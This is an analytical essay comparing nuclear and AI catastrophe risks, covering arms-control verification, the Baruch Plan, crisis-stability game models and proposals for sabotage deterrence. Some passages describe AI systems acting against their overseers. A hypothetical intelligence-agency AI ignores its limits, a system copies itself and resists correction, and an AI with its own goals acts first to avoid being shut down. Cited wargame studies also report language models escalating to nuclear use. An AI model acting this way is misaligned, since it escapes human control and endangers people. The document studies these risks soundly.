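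The historical evidence for the trade-off is fairly good. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors because it believed the United States would use what they learned to overthrow Saddam Hussein. The obstruction helped convince other governments that he was hiding weapons, and so contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, France wanted inspections to ensure Germany remained weaker, while Britain feared that inspectors would discover British weaknesses. Coe and Vaynman estimate that the arms races they studied account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries.

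### Warheads

Countries can use satellites to count each other's missile silos, bombers and submarines without permission. Most Cold War agreements covered only what each side could monitor by itself, which is why the SALT I agreement of 1972 limited missile launchers rather than warheads. Warheads were harder to count because a truck can carry several and a bunker can hide them.

The trade-off also varies between stages of production. Reactors and enrichment plants are large, few and slow, so inspectors can check a ban on making plutonium or highly enriched uranium at a small number of sites. Turning that material into a weapon is a smaller job. A state could do it quickly at any of its many military bases and disguise it as testing of ordinary explosives, so checking a ban on this stage would require inspectors at all of those bases.

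Even an inspector standing next to a warhead cannot easily verify it, because the radiation that proves it is real also reveals how it works. To avoid this, the physicists Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston and the computer scientist Boaz Barak proposed in 2014 that inspectors send neutrons through a warhead onto detectors that the owner had secretly preloaded with the opposite of the expected pattern. A genuine warhead would produce a uniform reading, revealing nothing about the design, and a fake would leave a visible difference. No treaty yet relies on this method, and none has limited the warheads that states keep in storage.

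Complete disarmament would be the hardest promise to verify, because ten hidden bombs matter far more when everyone else has none than when each side is allowed a hundred.

### AI chips and model training

AI is easiest to monitor at the beginning of its supply chain. Very few factories can make the most advanced chips, and a data centre that holds 100,000 of them is a large building that uses an enormous amount of electricity. Hatz found that several proposals for governing AI treat chips much as nuclear agreements treat plutonium and enriched uranium. Under one, "Chips for Peace", member states would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely and limit non-members' access to chips.

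Knowing what the chips are doing is much harder. From outside, a data centre training a dangerous model looks like one answering customers' questions. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) compares technologies by how easily an observer can distinguish their military and civilian uses, and by how deeply they are built into the economy and the armed forces. Because AI's military and civilian uses are hard to distinguish, inspections would need to be more intrusive, and because AI is so widely used, they would expose more secrets.

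*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, a 2023 paper by the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit, proposes a possible way to verify that developers follow rules on AI training. Chips would occasionally store a snapshot of the model they were training. Developers would keep a record of each training run, and inspectors would check whether the snapshots on a sample of chips matched the records. Governments would also have to track chip sales so that nobody could secretly stockpile chips. The design aims to keep models and training data confidential, but it needs chips that their owners can't tamper with, and states would have to trust that the checking equipment wasn't being used to spy on them.

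That trust may be harder to establish than it is for warheads. A state that steals a warhead design can't use it without plutonium or enriched uranium, whereas a rival that copies a trained model's file can run the model immediately if it has enough chips. The same data centre may hold company secrets and be used by an intelligence agency.

A limit on chips would also become less effective over time, because better methods keep reducing the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability. A limit that catches every dangerous training run today could miss some in a few years. Rough rules, such as a cap on the very largest training runs, look most practical because a small violation would not decide the outcome. A complete ban on superintelligence would be much more like complete nuclear disarmament, where one small violation could be decisive.

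### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs and holding about nine, proposed to avoid most of these difficulties by giving dangerous nuclear work to an international authority. Bernard Baruch told the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June, "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams 2005).

The idea came from a report written that spring by a group under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal. The group doubted that inspectors could police nuclear plants run by rival governments, because the same plants could serve peaceful or military purposes. If an international authority alone could own uranium mines and run enrichment plants, any national plant would be illegal, whatever its purpose. Inspectors would then only need to find the plant, not prove what its owner intended.

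Baruch added automatic punishment for violations and insisted that no state could veto it. Under his plan, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock once the controls were working. The Soviet Union proposed banning nuclear weapons and destroying existing ones within three months, with controls to come later, and it wanted to keep the veto.

Each side asked the other to take the first risk. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to foreign surveyors and give up its bomb project while the United States still had bombs. American planners, who then knew little about what to target, would also have learned a good deal about Soviet industry from the surveys. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have given up its bombs with no assurance that the Soviet Union wasn't building any.

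The Commission approved the American approach at the end of 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet Union could still block it in the Security Council. According to *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, a forum post on the plan's relevance to superintelligence, haggling continued until the first Soviet bomb test in 1949, and the Commission was dissolved in 1952. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, had much weaker powers.

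Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, studied the period from 1944 to 1951 for lessons about AI. They found that a frightening new technology can win broad support for radical schemes that would normally seem naive, though the support may be shallow or cynical. In this case, support weakened as the Cold War began, governments worried about their sovereignty, and politicians manoeuvred at home. Secrecy also led officials to make worse decisions and trust each other less, because they could not discuss the atomic bomb openly. They also concluded that technical experts can matter a great deal but need political skill, and that policy in such a period is more likely to be improvised than to follow a grand strategy.

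Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, put more weight on fairness. In their view, the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it looked like an attempt to make American dominance permanent, and an AI agreement that preserved one country's lead would look the same to that country's rivals. But better terms might not have been enough in 1946, because Stalin had already ordered a rapid programme to build a bomb and would probably have refused any plan that left the Soviet Union without one.

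### Did the Non-Proliferation Treaty work?

The NPT, which opened for signature in 1968, was less ambitious. The five states that had already tested nuclear weapons could keep them but promised to pursue disarmament. The other members promised not to acquire any and accepted inspections of their civilian nuclear plants.

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today. Of the four outside the original five, India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea left it. South Africa dismantled its bombs before joining in 1991.

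The low number of members that sought a bomb is weak evidence that the treaty restrained them, because states that did not want one had the least reason to stay out. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016) by accounting for how inclined each state was to join such treaties, and still found that members were less likely to seek nuclear weapons. Their correction is only as good as their estimate of what governments wanted, which nobody can observe directly.

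The historian Francis Gavin argued in *Strategies of Inhibition* (2015) that the United States held back the spread of nuclear weapons with alliances and threats as well as treaties. In the 1970s it pressed both South Korea and Taiwan to abandon suspected weapons programmes. The Non-Proliferation Treaty gave Washington a rule to invoke and inspectors to supply evidence. Washington also had influence because both governments depended on American protection, and nobody has comparable influence over the United States, Russia or China.

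Boudreaux and colleagues think the NPT became possible once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. A similar agreement could emerge for AI, since neither the United States nor China wants a terrorist group to have a system that designs pathogens. Such an agreement would not restrain the two leading developers any more than the NPT restrained the superpowers.

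### The position in late 2026

New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. It had capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, with inspections and regular exchanges of data. The monitoring had failed earlier, when Russia suspended its part in the treaty's transparency process in 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, as described in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*. *Trump's Nuclear Deal has a Three-Body Problem* (Averre, 2026) notes that the expiry left the two countries with no binding limits on their arsenals. The expiry also removed a source of information, though it did not add warheads to either side. The missile gap showed how badly governments can overestimate a rival's forces without such information.

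Trump wants a new agreement that includes China. He met Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen on 19 November, the first summit of the three leaders. Their "Declaration toward Peace" repeated that nobody can win a nuclear war and promised talks on reducing nuclear risks, but AMAC found no weapons reductions, inspections or timetable in the declaration's nuclear provisions. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association said the meeting could at best begin a process leading to sustained talks, according to the Associated Press's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026).

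NPT members failed to agree on a final document at their review conferences in 2015 and 2022. These failures show discontent with the treaty, but it remains in force for all its members.

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI. Xi and Joe Biden agreed in 2024 that humans must control the decision to fire nuclear weapons, but little more happened until May 2026, when Xi and Trump agreed to start a dialogue between their governments, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Officials held the first round in September during trade negotiations, Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. On 25 September, at the end of Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a "US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication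 channel' for AI incidents* (2026) adds that the next exchange was due by November.

The announcement gave no starting date for the channel. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted that it also did not specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what information the two sides would share. Paul Triolo, a technology policy analyst, told VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first have to make their own AI companies report serious incidents, then agree on when to notify each other and employ technical staff to do it. One likely reason to use the channel would be an AI agent from one country breaking into websites in the other.

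In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still said the United States and China were establishing the AI channel. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported that he also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The next round was set for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri argued in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system.

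Bessent also said that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the meeting mentions this. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Even a written promise would be hard to check, because software that recommends a decision can look the same from outside as software that makes it.

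None of this sets a binding limit on frontier AI. The European Union's AI Act binds companies that sell in Europe, including American ones, but it is regional law and does not cover military systems. The Council of Europe opened a treaty on AI for signature in 2024, but China did not take part in the negotiations, and the treaty excludes national defence. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that China wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI. Trump, however, has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation".

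### A cause or a symptom?

If rivalry is why states build weak institutions, then the institutions explain little beyond the rivalry itself. John Mearsheimer's *The False Promise of International Institutions* (1994) defends a version of this view, arguing that institutions mostly reflect the distribution of power and have very little effect of their own on whether states go to war. In his account, powerful states create institutions when it serves their interests and ignore them otherwise.

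Robert Keohane and Lisa Martin replied in *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory* (1995) that power and interests do shape institutions, but that states with a common interest often fail to cooperate because they can't trust or observe one another. Institutions help by supplying information and making promises more credible. They added that governments would have little reason to spend so much effort on institutions that made no difference.

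Several events fit Mearsheimer's view. Russia stopped New START's monitoring after relations collapsed over Ukraine. In March 2003 international inspectors reported that they had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme in Iraq, and the United States invaded anyway. VOA reports that Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, thinks current relations between Washington and Beijing may not allow much more than the modest results of the September summit.

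The treaties that rivals did sign are harder for him to explain, though a treaty signed while relations were improving provides little evidence against his view. Coe and Vaynman attribute the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles to a milder trade-off between transparency and security, but relations had also improved because Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power since the earlier, failed round of talks.

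The agreements between the world wars are better evidence. The same mutually suspicious governments limited battleships but not armies or aircraft, so hostility can't explain the difference. Coe and Vaynman argue that spies could count large warships under construction, while limits on armies and aircraft would have required inspectors. What states can verify therefore affects what they agree to, even if their rivalry stays the same. This supports the institutionalists' point about information, although the information came from spies, not an international body.

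Weak international institutions are probably more of an independent cause of AI catastrophe than of nuclear catastrophe. Britain and France have little need for nuclear limits between them because they have good relations. But friendly states would still need common AI safety rules, because their companies would keep competing and an accident in one country could harm others.

Among the great powers, though, much of the weakness comes from the rivalry itself, so the effects of the two causes overlap.

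### Which capacities serve both risks

Some of the work needed to strengthen institutions would help with both risks, but much of it is specific to one technology.

| Capacity | Use against nuclear risk | Use against AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency contact between governments | Explaining an accidental launch | Warning of an AI system out of control |
| Checks that keep secrets hidden | Confirming that a warhead is real | Confirming what a developer trained |
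| Satellite monitoring | Counting silos and bombers | Finding large data centres |
| Inspection of enrichment plants | Detecting a weapons programme | None |
| Records of chip sales | Very little | Finding secret stocks of chips |
| Incident reports from AI companies | Little, unless the incident affects military systems | Learning from failures before they grow |

Nuclear verification methods only partly carry over to AI. Neutron detectors can't be used to inspect a training run, and satellite images can show a data centre but not what is running inside it. The principle of proving one fact without revealing others is mainly what carries over, along with experience of negotiating how much an inspector may see.

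Emergency contact between governments is the easiest capacity to extend from nuclear crises to AI crises, because the same telephone line can carry either kind of warning. The expertise behind it transfers less easily, since an officer who can tell a missile from a radar fault may be unable to judge whether a report about a runaway AI system is true.

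## Crisis instability

A hotline helps only if both governments would rather talk than strike first. Even if neither wanted war when a confrontation began, one may attack because it believes the other is about to, or because it expects to be much weaker in a few years. AI could strengthen both motives by changing how much a first strike achieves, how quickly leaders have to decide, and how fast power shifts between states.

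### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), the economist Thomas Schelling asked whether two rational governments could frighten each other into war. He studied the same problem in the case of a homeowner who takes a gun downstairs to investigate a noise at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave, but each may shoot for fear that the other is about to.

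A simple game with invented numbers shows how they could. Two nuclear-armed states each decide whether to wait or strike. The table gives the result for the state making the choice.

| This state's choice | The other state waits | The other state strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | −10 |
| Strike | −5 | −8 |

Peace is the best outcome for both. A state that strikes first still loses 5, because the victim retaliates with its surviving missiles. But if war is coming anyway, a state that strikes loses 8, while a state that waits loses 10.

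If the other state will strike with probability *p*, waiting gives −10*p* on average and striking gives −5(1 − *p*) − 8*p*. Striking is better once *p* is more than 5/7, or about 71%. This threshold depends on the losses from the two possible mistakes. Striking a rival who would have waited loses 5 unnecessarily, and waiting when the rival strikes loses 2 more than striking would have. If more accurate missiles reduce the loss from striking a rival who would have waited from 5 to 2, the two mistakes become equally bad and the threshold falls to 50%.

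Schelling found that a small fear of attack does not grow as each side worries about the other's worries, provided both sides are rational and know the basic risks. In the version of his paper in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980), each state has some known chance of attacking by accident or through irrationality, and mutual fear either adds nothing to this danger or makes an attack certain. With the payoffs above, if that chance is 70% for both states, both still choose to wait. If it is 72% for just one of them, the other strikes to protect itself, the first state foresees this, and both choose to strike.

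### Warnings and false alarms

The danger can grow gradually if fear makes mistakes more likely. Schelling gave warning systems as an example. Making a system more sensitive reduces the chance that it misses a real attack but increases the chance of a false alarm. A state that fears an attack makes its system more sensitive and so becomes more likely to launch by mistake. Its rival then has more to fear and does the same.

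In Schelling's model, two states with identical warning systems and equal chances of attacking deliberately would both prefer to have no warning systems. But an agreement to use less sensitive systems would be hard to enforce, because neither state can see how much evidence the other requires before it launches. Schelling suggested that the richer state might instead pay to improve its rival's system.

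How seriously to take an alarm also depends on how likely an attack seemed beforehand. Suppose a system reports 90% of real attacks and has a 1% chance of a false alarm when there is no attack. On a quiet day, when the chance of an attack is 1 in 10,000, an alarm raises it to just under 1%. In a crisis, when leaders already put the chance at 5%, the same alarm raises it to 83%, well above the 71% threshold. If a second, independent system of the same quality detects nothing, the chance falls to 32%, and waiting is again the better choice. These numbers are invented too, but they show how much the decision can depend on having time for a second check.

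The United States had such a false alarm on 3 June 1980. Displays at Strategic Air Command headquarters showed two submarine-launched missiles approaching, and then more. Bomber crews started their engines, and a flying command post took off in Hawaii. But officers at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which ran the warning network, saw no sign of an attack in their sensor data, and the alert ended.

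Senators Barry Goldwater and Gary Hart reported on the incident to the Senate Armed Services Committee that October. A faulty computer chip had caused the false alarm. NORAD tested its communication lines by continually sending messages that reported zero missiles, and the chip had changed some of the zeros to twos. The same fault caused another alarm three days after the first.

People recognised the error partly because displays in different command centres disagreed. Relations with the Soviet Union were bad after its invasion of Afghanistan, but the two countries were not in a military confrontation that morning. The incident is good evidence that warning systems fail in ways their designers don't expect, but much weaker evidence about how close the world came to war, since the checks worked.

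### Fighting now to avoid weakness later

A state can also choose war without expecting an imminent attack. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) asks why states fight when they could agree to the likely outcome of a war and avoid the damage. One answer it gives is that a state that is growing stronger can't credibly promise not to use its strength later. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) argues that large, rapid shifts in power cause several kinds of war by creating this commitment problem.

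Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 100 to each. One is declining, and has a 50% chance of winning a war now but only a 20% chance later. Each side loses 10 by fighting, whether or not it wins. If the declining state fights now, it gets 50 − 10 = 40 on average.

If the declining state waits, its rival will have an 80% chance of winning, so war will be worth 80 − 10 = 70 to the rival. The rival will then accept no less than 70 in a negotiation, which leaves at most 30 for the declining state. Fighting now is worth 40 to the declining state, so it fights now.

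Both states would prefer a lasting deal that gave the declining state 45 and its rival 55 to fighting now, which would get each only 40. But the rival would have reason to break the deal once it could get 70 by force, and the declining state knows this.

A slower shift makes a bargain possible. If the declining state's chance of winning falls only to 40%, war will later be worth 50 to its rival. The declining state can then get up to 50 by negotiation, so any deal that gives it between 40 and 50 is better than fighting now. In this model, preventive war makes sense only if the shift in the chance of winning is larger than the two sides' combined costs of war, measured as a share of the stake. Those costs are 20% here, while the shift is 30 percentage points in the first case and 10 in the second.

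German leaders in 1914 feared that within a few years Russia would be too strong to defeat, and many historians think this made them readier for war. But states often accept decline. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme before its first bomb test in 1964 but decided against it. Powell's mechanism explains why a state might fight, but leaders also have to believe that the shift in power is coming and that war would stop it.

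### How AI could change these calculations

Maas, Matteucci and Cooke describe six routes by which military AI could contribute to nuclear escalation. One is an automated launch decision. AI could also help a state carry out cyberattacks on its rival's command systems, spread false information during a crisis, or cause failures in supporting systems such as electricity grids. Several of the effects they describe correspond to quantities in the two models.

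The first is decision time. In a chapter of RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, warns of a "flash war". Automated systems on each side would respond to one another before people understood what was happening, perhaps too fast for a hotline to help. He compares this to the 2010 stock market flash crash. In the example of the two warning systems, a leader without time for the second check would act on a probability of 83% instead of 32%.

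AI could also give leaders more time to look for errors, by analysing sensor data in seconds rather than minutes. But a rival that fears a faster response may speed up its own attack, and both sides could end up with less time than before. Software that combined all warning data into one assessment might also hide the kind of disagreement that exposed the false alarm in 1980.

Better tracking of hidden weapons would change the payoffs directly. States put missiles on submarines and mobile launchers so that enough survive an attack to strike back. Maas and colleagues mention cheap underwater drones that could follow submarines. In the game, a state that can find more of its rival's missiles loses less by striking first, perhaps 2 instead of 5. A state whose own missiles are easier to find loses more by waiting for an attack, perhaps 13 instead of 10.

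| Who can find hidden missiles | Cost of striking first | Cost of waiting for an attack | Striking pays above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither state | 5 | 10 | 71% |
| Only this state | 2 | 10 | 50% |
| Only its rival | 5 | 13 | 50% |
| Both states | 2 | 13 | 29% |

The better-equipped state's rival also has more reason to strike, because it may feel that it has to use its missiles before it loses them. If both states can find hidden missiles, the threshold falls so low that striking would be the better choice even for the leader who still saw a 32% chance of attack after the second check. Maas and colleagues add that a drone can have this effect just by being near a submarine, because the submarine's owner can't tell whether the drone is there to watch or to prepare an attack.

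States might also misjudge what AI can do. In the territorial dispute, suppose one state thinks it has a 60% chance of winning and the other thinks its chance is 70%. If each expects to lose 10 by fighting, the first wants at least 50 and the second at least 60, so no division of 100 will satisfy both. Rendall and colleagues note that a state might also enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival has already broken into its computer systems.

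A sudden lead in AI could produce the rapid shift that makes preventive war attractive. LawAI describes Leopold Aschenbrenner's claim that superintelligent AI could use sensors to find a rival's nuclear weapons and billions of tiny drones to disable them, though LawAI is unsure about this. If Aschenbrenner is right, a government might face a change as large as the fall from 50% to 20% before it could build new defences.

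Rendall and colleagues doubt that a government would attack for this reason today. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power bombing another's data centres over apparently harmless research. Some analysts propose threatening to sabotage a rival's project instead. But the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and clear signs that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself could cause similar alarm. Taiwan adds to the danger because it produces many of the world's advanced chips and is already a possible cause of war.

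### Who decides to launch

Maas and colleagues found few states seriously interested in fully automating nuclear command. The main precedent is the Soviet Union's Perimeter, or "Dead Hand". Once switched on during a crisis, it could start a mostly automatic launch if its sensors detected a nuclear attack and it had lost contact with the Kremlin. A few human operators remained in the system.

Perimeter could have made an accidental launch more likely, but it could also have made a hasty one less likely. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on it, argued that leaders who were sure of retaliation could wait instead of launching on an unclear warning. Waiting would not have helped if the sensors were wrong and communications failed at the same time.

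Several governments have since promised to keep people in control of nuclear weapons. The 2022 joint commitment by the United States, Britain and France covers actions critical to informing or carrying out a decision to use them. The 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi covers only the decision itself. The promise that Trump and Xi reportedly made in Shenzhen is broader than the 2024 agreement, but unwritten. Russia, which inherited Perimeter, was not part of either agreement with Xi.

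Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep such a promise, since automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. A promise about the final decision would also leave much of the danger in place. If a president has six minutes to decide and an AI system reports 95% confidence that missiles are coming, the president formally controls the launch but has little basis for disagreeing with the system.

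### Language models in wargames

Researchers have tested how language models behave when they play national leaders. One such study, from King's College, is among scores of similar projects on AI and nuclear war, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues tested five language models. In each simulation, one model controlled eight imaginary countries for 14 turns and chose from 27 actions ranging from negotiation to nuclear attack. The simulations began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no crisis. All five models escalated, sometimes suddenly, and often built up weapons. Nuclear attacks were rare. Some models produced justifications based on deterrence or the advantage of striking first.

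In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play opposing leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in about 95% of the games, though all-out nuclear attacks were rare. No model surrendered or fully gave way. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in games with no fixed end but escalated much more when it faced a deadline, which suggests that time pressure can affect AI models as well as people.

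Neither experiment included human players, so the results can't show that models are more warlike than people. *Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compared models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models' choices broadly resembled the experts' but could be more aggressive. The results also varied with the model and with how the researchers set up the simulated discussion.

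The experiments have other limits. Losing a simulated city has no real consequences for a model, and a long list of military options may encourage the model to use them. Payne's sample was small, and developers have since released much more capable models. The results give good reason not to let a language model make launch decisions, which few governments seem to want. They are less informative about a more likely use, in which tired officials ask a model to summarise intelligence or suggest responses.

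### Fearon's reply: countermeasures

Fearon argues in his chapter of the RAND volume that AI is unlikely to end nuclear deterrence. A successful first strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons at almost the same moment. Thousands of things would have to go right in an operation that nobody could test beforehand. Even a superintelligence could not estimate the chance of success with much confidence.

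The defender can also make the attacker's task harder by building decoys, moving its missiles at random and disconnecting its command systems from outside networks. Fearon relays a suggestion that submarines could hide in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai, where enemy ships can't follow. If missile defences became almost perfect, a state could smuggle small nuclear bombs into its rival's territory. *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*, an interview with two Carnegie Endowment researchers, covers the same possible threats to deterrence, including attacks on command networks and better missile defences.

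In the bargaining example, nuclear deterrence prevents war only if the declining state believes that deterrence will last. Suppose that nuclear retaliation raises each side's losses from war from 10 to 40. The declining state, whose chance of winning is about to fall from 50% to 20%, would get only 10 by fighting now but could get up to 60 by waiting, because war would later be worth just 40 to its rival. It therefore has no reason to start a preventive war. But if it expects AI to remove its ability to retaliate, so that its rival could later take everything without losses, it would get nothing by waiting and does better to fight now.

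Fearon accepts that AI could make a first strike somewhat more likely to succeed. He doubts that this would tempt a leader into a planned attack and worries more about reciprocal fear during an intense crisis. Cyber weapons might even discourage attacks a little, since a government that suspects a rival has tampered with its systems can't be sure its attack will work.

He makes a strong case that deterrence can survive, but a weaker one about how dangerous the adjustment would be. A state whose submarines suddenly became easy to find might need years to build a better deterrent, and would be most afraid during that time. Some countermeasures would also create new risks. Unauthorized people could get hold of a bomb hidden in a rival's city, and its discovery could start the crisis it was meant to deter.

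### Kreps's reply: clarity

Sarah Kreps, also writing in the RAND volume, thinks the most dangerous time is the long, uncertain period before AGI, when states know little about each other's capabilities and assume the worst. Reaching AGI faster, with enough openness for rivals to follow each other's progress, could therefore make war less likely.

She expects that AGI will help governments understand a crisis. It could simulate how a rival would interpret a blockade, for example, or estimate whether sanctions would escalate the conflict. Governments and companies could run separate simulations with common methods, without sharing their secrets. Even partial agreement about the likely results of a move could prevent some misunderstandings.

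Kreps acknowledges that a state that reveals its progress may fall behind one that keeps quiet, and that leaders may trust a simulation that is wrong. Fearon's chapter raises the more basic problem that there are too few real cases to check forecasts of nuclear crises against. It would therefore be hard to tell whether an AI system had made the forecasts better or merely more convincing.

Speed also has opposite effects in the two models. A faster transition shortens the period in which states misjudge each other, but it makes the shift in power more abrupt. A gradual fall to 40% leaves room for a deal that a sudden fall to 20% does not. Kreps's argument therefore works best if all the leading states advance together. Rendall and colleagues mention that AI could help states make binding promises, which might eventually solve the commitment problem, but nobody has shown how a government would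 prove that it could not override such a promise.

### Do crises make an AI catastrophe likelier?

A government in a crisis might release an AI system before testing it properly, or give it more control than it would in peacetime. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* argues that the advantage of being first could lead the United States or China to launch an unfinished and unsafe AGI just to stop the other from deploying first. This resembles reciprocal fear, with deployment in place of a nuclear strike.

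Suppose an intelligence agency has an AI system that can break into computer networks but sometimes ignores its limits. In ordinary times, the agency might spend six months testing it. If officials think war could begin next week, they might use it at once, give it access to more networks and stop requiring a person to approve each action. They might also be reluctant to switch it off when it misbehaved, because their rival's system would still be running.

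The evidence for this is thin and mostly indirect. Brundage reports that leading AI companies reserve the right to relax their safeguards if competitors do, and that external testing before release sometimes took months but was down to days or weeks by 2025. This shows that competition can weaken precautions, but the companies were competing for customers rather than preparing for war. Maas and colleagues note reports that both sides in the war in Ukraine have used drones capable of full autonomy, though it is hard to establish whether anyone used them that way. Losing control of a drone is also very different from losing control of a system that can copy itself and resist correction.

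A crisis could instead make leaders more careful. A president who fears an accidental war may forbid the use of any system that could provoke one, and generals may prefer weapons they know. Fear would plausibly lead to haste more often, but neither the RAND chapters nor the work on military AI by Maas and colleagues documents a government abandoning safety tests on an advanced AI system because of a military crisis.

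Rendall and colleagues describe another form of mutual fear, between people and the AI itself. People might want to shut down a powerful system before it could escape their control. A system with goals of its own might anticipate this and act first, even if both sides would have done better by cooperating. This could happen without a confrontation between states, although such a confrontation could leave people less time to notice the danger.

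Crisis instability is therefore a major cause of nuclear risk but probably a minor cause of AI risk. A nuclear war can begin within minutes of a mistaken warning, using weapons that are already in place. A crisis can cause an AI catastrophe only if someone has a sufficiently dangerous system at the time and is willing to use it too early. Most of AI's effects in this area directly increase the risk of nuclear war. Measures such as better-protected missiles and more time for decisions would reduce those effects, but they would do little about the risk that a developer loses control of its AI in peacetime.

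## Causes that lower one risk and raise the other

Rivalry, weak institutions and crisis instability each raise both risks, though by different amounts. Some other conditions lower one risk and raise the other. For example, a government that threatens to bomb a rival's data centres may delay superintelligence but make war more likely. Such causes lower the correlation between the two risks, as does anything that would let one catastrophe prevent the other.

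### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A state that sees a rival approaching superintelligence threatens to sabotage the project, because the rival might use the system to dominate everyone else or might lose control of it. If the rival believes the threat, it holds back, and the first state has to hold back too because its own data centres are just as exposed. AI then advances more slowly, which leaves more time for safety research.

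*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how sabotage could escalate from cyberattacks and tampering with a model's training to the destruction of data centres or chip supply chains. The precedents it cites are American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme, Allied sabotage of Germany's during the Second World War, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. These cases show that a state can disrupt a rival's secret project. They are weaker evidence about the risk of war, since neither Iran nor wartime Germany had nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

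The threat's power to deter depends on how reliable the sabotage is. Suppose a government values being first to superintelligence at 100, and trying costs it 10. If sabotage has an 80% chance of stopping the project, trying is still worth 20 − 10 = 10 on average, so the government goes ahead. Sabotage alone deters it only if the chance of stopping the project is above 90%. At 50%, trying is worth 40, and the rival would have to threaten further losses of more than 40, such as damage to power stations or military bases.

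In MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis argues that sabotage would delay an AI project without stopping it. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a non-profit that wants an international halt to superintelligence, but the essay gives only his own view.) Developers can return to an earlier copy of a damaged model, and Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's enrichment plant, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges within its reach. In the tabletop exercises he has seen, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's AI projects but never halted them. He therefore expects that a state trying to deter its rival would drift towards threatening targets unrelated to AI, which he considers much more dangerous.

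Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, list seven conditions that make nuclear deterrence effective and find that AI sabotage clearly lacks four and may lack the other three. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that their proposal works by disrupting a project early, as the United States has tried to do with Iran, so it does not have to meet every condition that nuclear retaliation does.

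| Condition | Nuclear deterrence | Wildeford and Delaney on AI | Hendrycks and Khoja's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clear line | A missile launch | Progress is gradual, with no obvious threshold | Fully automated AI research is a usable line, and some ambiguity can help |
| Visibility | States can see an attack coming | A rival may hide its data centres or what its AI can do | Pressure from threats can lead rivals to accept inspections |
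| Knowing who attacked | Usually obvious | AI may help an attacker to pose as someone else | The threat deters even if nobody could identify the saboteur |
| A reliable response | Enough missiles survive to retaliate | Developers can rebuild or move a project | Large data centres are hard to hide underground, and delay is useful in itself |

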